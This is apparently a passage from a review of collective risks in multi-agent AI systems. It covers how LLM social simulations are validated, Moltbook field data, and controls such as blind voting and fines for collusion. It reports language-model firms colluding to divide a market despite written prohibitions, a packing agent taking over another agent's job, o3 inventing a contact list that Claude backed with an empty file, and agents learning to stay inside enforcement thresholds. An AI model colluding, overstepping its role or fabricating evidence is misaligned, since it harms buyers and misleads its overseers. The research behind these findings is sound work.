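| Risk identification | Choose a harmful pattern | Reviewers approve faulty code together |
| Microspecification | State exactly which local rules might produce it | Each reviewer sees earlier verdicts and follows them |
| Generative experimentation | Build those rules and see whether the pattern appears | Vary the number of reviewers and what they can see |
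| Intervention design | Change the model or the rules to stop it | Hide verdicts until every reviewer has voted |
| Observational validation | Compare the results with real use | Check records from working teams |

If the records don't match the experiment, the researchers return to the second stage, because their rules may be incomplete or wrongly set.

An explanation must also meet three conditions, which Pierucci and colleagues adapted from the linguist Noam Chomsky's standards for theories of grammar. It has *descriptive adequacy* if its proposed rules can produce the pattern, *explanatory adequacy* if they identify the process that produces it, and *observational adequacy* if evidence from real use supports that process.

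In the example, the team might approve faulty code together because its members follow earlier verdicts or because they are copies that all overlook the same kind of bug. Both explanations fit the approvals, and only an experiment that hides earlier verdicts from the reviewers can show which is right. The remedies also differ, because hiding verdicts does not help reviewers who all miss the same kind of bug.

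*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) criticises much existing work for treating a whole simulation as sound because its agents behave believably. Believable agents can still produce the right pattern for the wrong reason.

### The case against the simulations

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) give the most thorough criticism in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, a review of 35 studies that used language-model agents to simulate people. In 22 of them, the main check was a subjective judgement, such as whether raters found the agents lifelike, and 15 had no other kind of check. Some researchers used a language model to rate language-model output. Others compared the style of simulated posts with that of real ones, even though they were studying something else, such as how information spreads.

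Most of the studies also relied on a single run, partly because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that one simulation with 100 agents cost about $5 on the cheapest OpenAI model in June 2025, so the 1,000 runs needed to vary two settings properly would cost $5,000.

Their deeper objection is that such a simulation may teach us little even if researchers run it often enough. Schelling's segregation model was unrealistic, but anyone could follow how its simple rules led to divided districts. A language model is too opaque for that, and no one has shown that it matches real people closely enough to serve as evidence about them. It may also repeat published findings from its training data, as Barrie and Törnberg suspected had happened in the naming game. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these simulations may be most useful for trying out ideas at an early stage.

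*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which appeared before the review's final version, is more hopeful. It argues that simulations could eventually produce data that researchers can use like data from human subjects. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) takes the middle position that simulations help to find patterns and hypotheses as long as researchers state the simulations' limits.

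For the risks of AI agents, the more important answer is that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed only studies that aimed to reproduce human behaviour, and left out those about completing tasks. Agents that stand in for voters have to resemble voters, but those in an experiment on coding agents only have to resemble other coding agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) doesn't reply to the review directly, but it defends this view, arguing that researchers should study societies of agents for their own sake and not as models of human ones.

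This removes only one requirement. An experiment still needs repeated runs and a test of its mechanism, and its agents must resemble those that companies deploy, with their various owners, tools and instructions. Lee and colleagues themselves hold that nobody has yet built a valid agent society, which they say would need members with their own objectives, common rules, the freedom to make decisions, and a large population that interacts over time. By that standard, most experiments on collective risk study something simpler.

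Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, accept much of the criticism but argue that, besides being realistic, a simulation should produce results that survive changes that ought not to matter. They gave GPT-5.2 the same character description in different formats in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where each player chooses whether to cooperate. The cooperation rate changed by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change in format changed another model's rate by one point.

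They therefore want a few checks from a study that only suggests a hypothesis, more from one that claims to have found a mechanism, and the most from one that recommends a policy. For a comparison between isolated and connected agents, this would mean repeating both conditions with several prompt formats and models. If the 25-point difference disappears when the prompt uses a table instead of a paragraph, it is weak evidence about agents in general.

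### Why watching a real group is not enough

Field data seem to avoid these problems because the agents and their surroundings are real, but an observer who cannot isolate the agents faces what the economist Charles Manski named the reflection problem in 1993. A person and their mirror image move together, and someone who knew nothing about mirrors could not tell from the movements alone which was causing the other to move. Similarly, each agent's behaviour resembles the group average partly because the average includes it.

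Suppose every agent in a market reads the same gloomy report. Let *x* be how gloomy it is, *y* how much one agent sells and *ȳ* the average sale. If an agent responds to both the report and the others, then

*y* = *cx* + *bȳ*,

where *c* is the strength of its response to the report and *b* the strength of its response to the group. Averaging over all the agents gives

*ȳ* = *cx* / (1 − *b*).

If agents ignore one another and respond strongly to the report (*b* = 0, *c* = 2), average sales are 2*x*. If they respond half as strongly to the report but also follow the group (*b* = 0.5, *c* = 1), average sales are also 2*x*. The two cases therefore can't be distinguished from reports and average sales alone, however long the record. An experimenter can distinguish them by showing the report to one isolated agent, which will sell 2*x* in the first case and *x* in the second.

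Mutual influence is also harder to identify when agents choose their contacts. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that observational data generally cannot separate contagion from the tendency of similar individuals to connect.

### Moltbook and the people behind it

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has supplied most of the field data so far. It opened on 28 January 2026, and Meta acquired it in March, according to a Reuters report listed in *Form Without Function* (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes it as a network of more than two million registered agents in which no human users take part.

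The second part of that description is doubtful. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected. The database showed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per account. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the same flaw to post as any agent.

Li tried to use the timing of posts to estimate how much of the activity was human. Most of the agents run on software that wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so regular posting suggests that an agent is acting without human intervention. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly, 54.8% posted irregularly and the rest fell in between. Li classifies the irregular accounts as human-influenced.

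Timing is only indirect evidence, since an agent may post irregularly because of a technical fault or because little on the site interests it. Neither the content of posts nor the details of the accounts' owners matched the timing categories. Li relies instead on a 44-hour shutdown in February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. But the paper contradicts itself about the restart. In one passage the irregular accounts return first, and in another the regular ones resume before people come back. The percentages are therefore rough, but the evidence that people could control agents does not depend on them.

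Li traced the first posts about a religion apparently founded by agents, and the first posts in which agents apparently declared themselves conscious, to accounts with irregular timing. None of the six best-known episodes began with an account whose timing was clearly regular. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, nearly all on a single day, and when two or more of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. An observer who took these accounts for independent agents would have mistaken this burst of comments for herding.

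Shared instructions can also create the appearance of a convention spreading among agents. Before the shutdown, 17.2% of posts mentioned "my human", a phrase in the instruction file that Moltbook gave to every agent. Agents may also have copied it from one another, but the file alone could explain why so many used it.

The pattern of votes is just as hard to interpret. A study summarised in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found that the top 10% of posts received almost 97% of upvotes. A cascade could cause this, but so could shared tastes among the agents, a feed that shows everyone the same few posts, or owners who vote with many accounts.

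Li, Han and colleagues looked for influence over a longer period of 100 days, using 3.1 million posts from about 179,000 agents. In the 42 forums they analysed, vocabularies grew further apart, and posts within many of the smaller, specialised forums became more alike. But agents that stayed in a forum for a long time did not change how they wrote. Newcomers already resembled the forum when they arrived, and those that resembled it most stayed active longest. A group can thus develop its own style, as one would expect if agents were picking up local habits, even when no member adapts to it.

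Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *MoltNet*, which covers the first month of activity by 148,000 agents. They report that agents respond strongly to social rewards and converge on the norms of their communities. The studies cover different periods and measure different things, so both may be partly right. Human owners make both sets of results harder to interpret, because an owner can choose an agent's forum, rewrite its instructions after a post does well, or abandon it. In the data, these decisions would look like the agent being drawn to a forum, responding to rewards, or leaving.

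Moltbook's operators could answer some of these questions with an experiment. If they gave one extra vote each to randomly selected new posts, any later difference in popularity between those posts and the rest would have to come from that vote. Running the experiment separately for accounts verified not to be under human control would show how much of the response came from the agents.

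## Which changes to the rules of interaction help

A designer can stop agents from copying one another's answers by hiding all answers until every agent has submitted its own. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a guide the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, recommends this "blind voting" and dozens of other controls. The institute ran no trials for the guide, but other researchers have tried some of the same changes, mostly in small experiments.

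### Independent answers first

According to the arithmetic of cascades, a blind vote among three independent agents is more accurate than a cascade of any length. But blind voting cannot remove an error that all the agents share. In the loan experiment by Bajaj and colleagues, turn order stopped mattering when the agents answered independently, yet the smaller model still approved almost everyone.

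The benefit can also disappear if one agent reads the whole debate and then decides. Huang and colleagues had seven analyst agents and three engineer agents debate how to fix a faulty phone, with a moderator agent making the decision. The engineers correctly diagnosed a software defect, and the moderator initially favoured their remedy, but in all four runs it chose the analysts' wrong one. Repetition could not have swayed a program that only counted votes, but the program would still have chosen the wrong remedy by seven votes to three.

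Agents can give a speaker's standing more weight than the evidence. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, five agents in a chain chose a patient's treatment. The second agent recommended the plan that medical guidelines supported, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a worse one. When the prompts did not mention the third agent's standing, the chain chose the right plan in all ten runs. When the prompts told the last two agents that the third was highly experienced, the chain chose the wrong plan in all ten, even though the same prompts warned that authorities can be wrong. In Gong and colleagues' tests, labelling a message as unverified made almost no difference. Leaving out praise for a speaker may therefore help more than adding a warning to a message, although the two studies used different tasks.

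Showing agents more information can also cause problems. Huang and colleagues had one agent divide the work on a coffee-shop market report among three others. The workers duplicated more of one another's work when they could also read the customer's request. Yet access to the original is the best-supported remedy for semantic drift. Giving each worker the exact wording of only the parts that concern it might reduce both duplication and drift, but neither study tried this.

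### Order, ranking and memory

Reid and colleagues also recommend varying the order in which agents speak, so that the same agent does not always set the starting point. Order would still affect individual decisions. In the loan experiment, a lender that drew a new order for each applicant would approve loans at the average rate across orders, but some applicants would be approved only because of the order drawn. Running each application in several orders and sending disagreements to a person would catch such cases, but it would take several times as many runs.

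Random ranking has a similar partial effect. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, it reduced herding in nearly all the models but did not eliminate it in any of them.

Reid and colleagues advise cutting or summarising long discussions in agents' memory, because false agreement tends to build up over many rounds. But Sun and colleagues found that repeated summarising weakens or loses restrictions. A system could avoid this problem by discarding old discussion while keeping instructions word for word, though that combination is untested. Replacing the agent is another option, because in Vaid's experiments, most of the effect of a bad example stayed behind in the first agent's context.

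### Who reads whom

When fewer agents read each message, errors spread less, but agents are also slower to correct them. Cutting enough links to bring an error's reproduction number below 1 does the same to an equally persuasive warning, so both die out. In the July 2026 case, OpenAI's agents abandoned a wrong theory about why their computers restarted because they could read one another's counterexamples. Cutting links therefore makes most sense where agents have little to learn from one another.

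Adding a mediator can help a group that cannot agree. Huang and colleagues gave three agents conflicting cultural values and asked them to plan a festival, while a fourth summarised the discussion and scored their agreement out of 10. When the fourth agent only summarised, one of three runs reached the target of 8, and not consistently. When it also proposed compromises, all three runs passed 8 early and stayed above it. However, these scores came from the mediator itself. A mediator that everyone reads is also a good target for an attacker. In simulations by Passaro and colleagues, far fewer committed agents were needed to overturn a convention when they held the best-connected positions.

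Reid and colleagues suggest rewording messages between agents to break up hidden signals and instructions that copy themselves. But rewording can also turn "must" into "should", so restrictions would have to skip this step.

### Mixing models

Reid and colleagues recommend mixing agents built on different models, which should share fewer blind spots. They caution against expecting too much from this, partly because Kim and colleagues found, in a study of more than 350 models, that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

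The other comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Labelling the file with who had created it and from what source would have addressed the problem more directly than adding another company's model.

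### Changing what agents gain

Some trials changed the agents' goals or incentives without changing their view of the group. Huang and colleagues had five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. Each could request between 2 and 8 units, and if the total exceeded 20, the server cut everyone's share sharply. If all five asked for 8, each received only 2, but they would have received 4 each if they had all asked for 4. Prompts that prioritised avoiding an overload led to less waste than prompts that prioritised the agent's own task, but overloads happened with every prompt.

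A fee for favours discouraged an alliance between agents but did not relieve the shortage of cheap processor time. Three agents each needed 10 hours on a shared processor, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage of its job could move another agent to the front of the queue. When this favour was free, the first and third agents tended to trade favours and use up all the cheap time. An $80 fee made their alliance short-lived, but by the time it ended they had used 16 of the cheap hours. That left too few for the second agent, which needed six to complete its first stage and could not afford the expensive rate.

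Penalties can also lead agents to behave in ways the designers did not intend. In a simulated warehouse, an agent whose job was packing lost points while it waited for items. In nine of ten runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it took over the picking agent's job. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, but they did not run a version without it.

### A market with enforced rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest trial of penalties. It reuses the market of Lin and colleagues, in which two firms often divide two goods between them without being told to collude.

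The researchers compared three versions of this market. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, every prompt contained a notice that prohibited coordinating output, dividing the market and restricting production. The notice said the firms' decisions might be monitored, but breaking the rules had no consequences. In the third, a program enforced published rules.

This program was not a language model. It checked the firms' quantities for four warning signs:

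- both firms changing their output in the same direction at once;
- their outputs staying unusually similar for several rounds;
- one firm dominating the market for a good;
- a firm concentrating on one good.

The program first warned a firm that triggered the rules. If the problem continued, it took 35% of the firm's profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. It could suspend a firm from the market for several rounds if coordination persisted. Two clean rounds earned a credit that reduced the penalty. Each round, both firms read a notice giving their own status, their rival's status and advice on how to recover. Apart from suspensions, the program never changed what the agents chose to produce.

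### Measuring how far the firms divided the market

The researchers scored collusion by combining two measures. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a good, so with two firms it runs from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two goods, divided by its average output.

Some concentration is normal in this market even when firms compete. With costs of 40 and 50, a competing firm would have about 64% of the market for its cheaper good and 36% for the other. Concentration would then be 0.64² + 0.36², or about 0.54, and specialisation would be about 0.27. If the firms divided the market completely, both measures would be 1, 86% above the competitive level for concentration and 267% above it for specialisation.

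The researchers sorted each run into a tier from 0 (no excess over the competitive level) to 4 (severe). A run fell into tier 4 if, for example, concentration was more than 80% above the competitive level or specialisation more than 150% above it. Each version had 90 runs, 15 for each of six line-ups. In three line-ups, both firms used the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and in the other three they used different ones.

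| Result | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average excess concentration | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Average excess specialisation (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |

Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six line-ups. The written prohibition had inconsistent effects. The average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. With 15 runs each, chance could explain much of either change. Using two different models did not prevent collusion; without rules, mixed pairs averaged 3.22 and identical pairs 2.98.

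### Why an instruction can fail where a fine works

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a simple condition. Let Δ*π* be the extra profit a firm makes in a round by colluding, *p* the probability that the rules catch it, and *S* the cost of the penalty if they do. Collusion stops paying when

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*.

In Lin and colleagues' market, a firm earns about 1,800 a round if the two firms divide the goods and 1,444 if they compete, so Δ*π* is 356. A 35% fine on 1,800 is 630, which deters a firm that expects to pay it at least 57% of the time. A 100% fine deters a firm that expects to pay it at least 20% of the time.

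The written prohibition left the extra 356 available and attached no penalty to it, and the same prompt told the agent to maximise long-run profit. After several rounds of dividing the market, an agent would see good profits and no punishment in its history, which gave it little reason to take the prohibition seriously. In the companion theory paper, *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that designers should make obeying the rules an agent's best option, because training and prompts may fail to constrain it under pressure.

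Instructions do work in some settings. In the study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a short warning against self-spreading ideas worked, probably because spreading those ideas earned the agents nothing and so the warning did not conflict with their goal. Huang and colleagues also conclude that warnings against collusion are often not enough, but they did not include such a warning in any of their three pricing conditions.

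### What the market trial leaves uncertain

The trial does not show that the fines changed the agents' behaviour, because agents under the enforced rules also received a new notice every round advising them to "diversify across commodities". This repeated, personal feedback might have changed their behaviour without the fines. A fourth version with the notices but no fines would test this.

The program also fined firms based on the same measures the researchers used to score collusion. A firm could avoid fines by making more of its second good while both firms kept total output low and prices high. The main results do not include prices, so they do not show whether buyers were better off. The firms' combined profit was 16% lower than without rules, but fines may account for part of the drop.

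The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the threat of penalties alone did not make the agents compete. Enforcement would be harder in a real market. This one had only two firms, which could not send messages, and the researchers knew the firms' costs, so they could calculate the competitive outcome. A real regulator might fine a firm that specialises only because it is good at making one product. The researchers also warn that agents may learn to stay just inside fixed thresholds.

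A penalty deters agents only if they know about it, but publishing a precise threshold lets agents see how far they can go. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers for automatic limits on shared resources secret, so that agents cannot game them. The notices in the market trial listed the kinds of behaviour under review but not the thresholds.

Somebody also needs the authority to impose fines. One company can set rules for all its own agents. In a marketplace shared by many companies, a seller profits from its agents' collusion, so it has little reason to stop it. Reid and colleagues therefore assign that task to the marketplace's common rules and its operator. On the open internet, no single body has that power.

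### How sceptical agents should be

A general instruction to distrust other agents guards against liars, but it can also lead a group to ignore the one member that has the decisive fact. More specific rules may reduce this problem. Reid and colleagues suggest giving one agent the job of dissenting, and Huang and colleagues propose a "minority report" that keeps the losing side's evidence in front of whoever decides. A minority report fits the phone experiment, where the three engineers had the right diagnosis, but Huang and colleagues did not test one. The moderator had already read the engineers' arguments, so a report that only repeated them might have changed nothing. The rule would probably have to make the moderator answer the engineers' evidence before choosing.

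### Testing the group that will run

Reid and colleagues advise developers to test the whole system as they plan to use it. They suggest starting with a few agents in a closed environment, then gradually adding agents and giving them more freedom. Testers should also cause faults on purpose, such as a missing agent, a corrupted result or two tools that contradict each other, and see whether the group limits the damage or makes it worse. Companies whose agents share a marketplace would need joint tests, because none of them controls the others' agents.

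Such tests quickly become expensive. A small group can settle on a different convention from a large one, so a test with only ten agents may mislead. If three sellers can each use any of ten models, there are 220 different line-ups to test. Rare failures also require many runs. Researchers need about 300 runs of the whole group to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one run in a hundred. Reid and colleagues say that these costs push researchers towards simplified simulations, which leaves a wide gap between what they test and what companies use.

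Tests also need to give agents the same software and instructions as the finished product. During ExploitGym, the software and instructions OpenAI uses in its products could make attacks on infrastructure far rarer. A test without them can greatly overstate the product's risk, and a product that later drops them can be far more dangerous than it appeared in testing.
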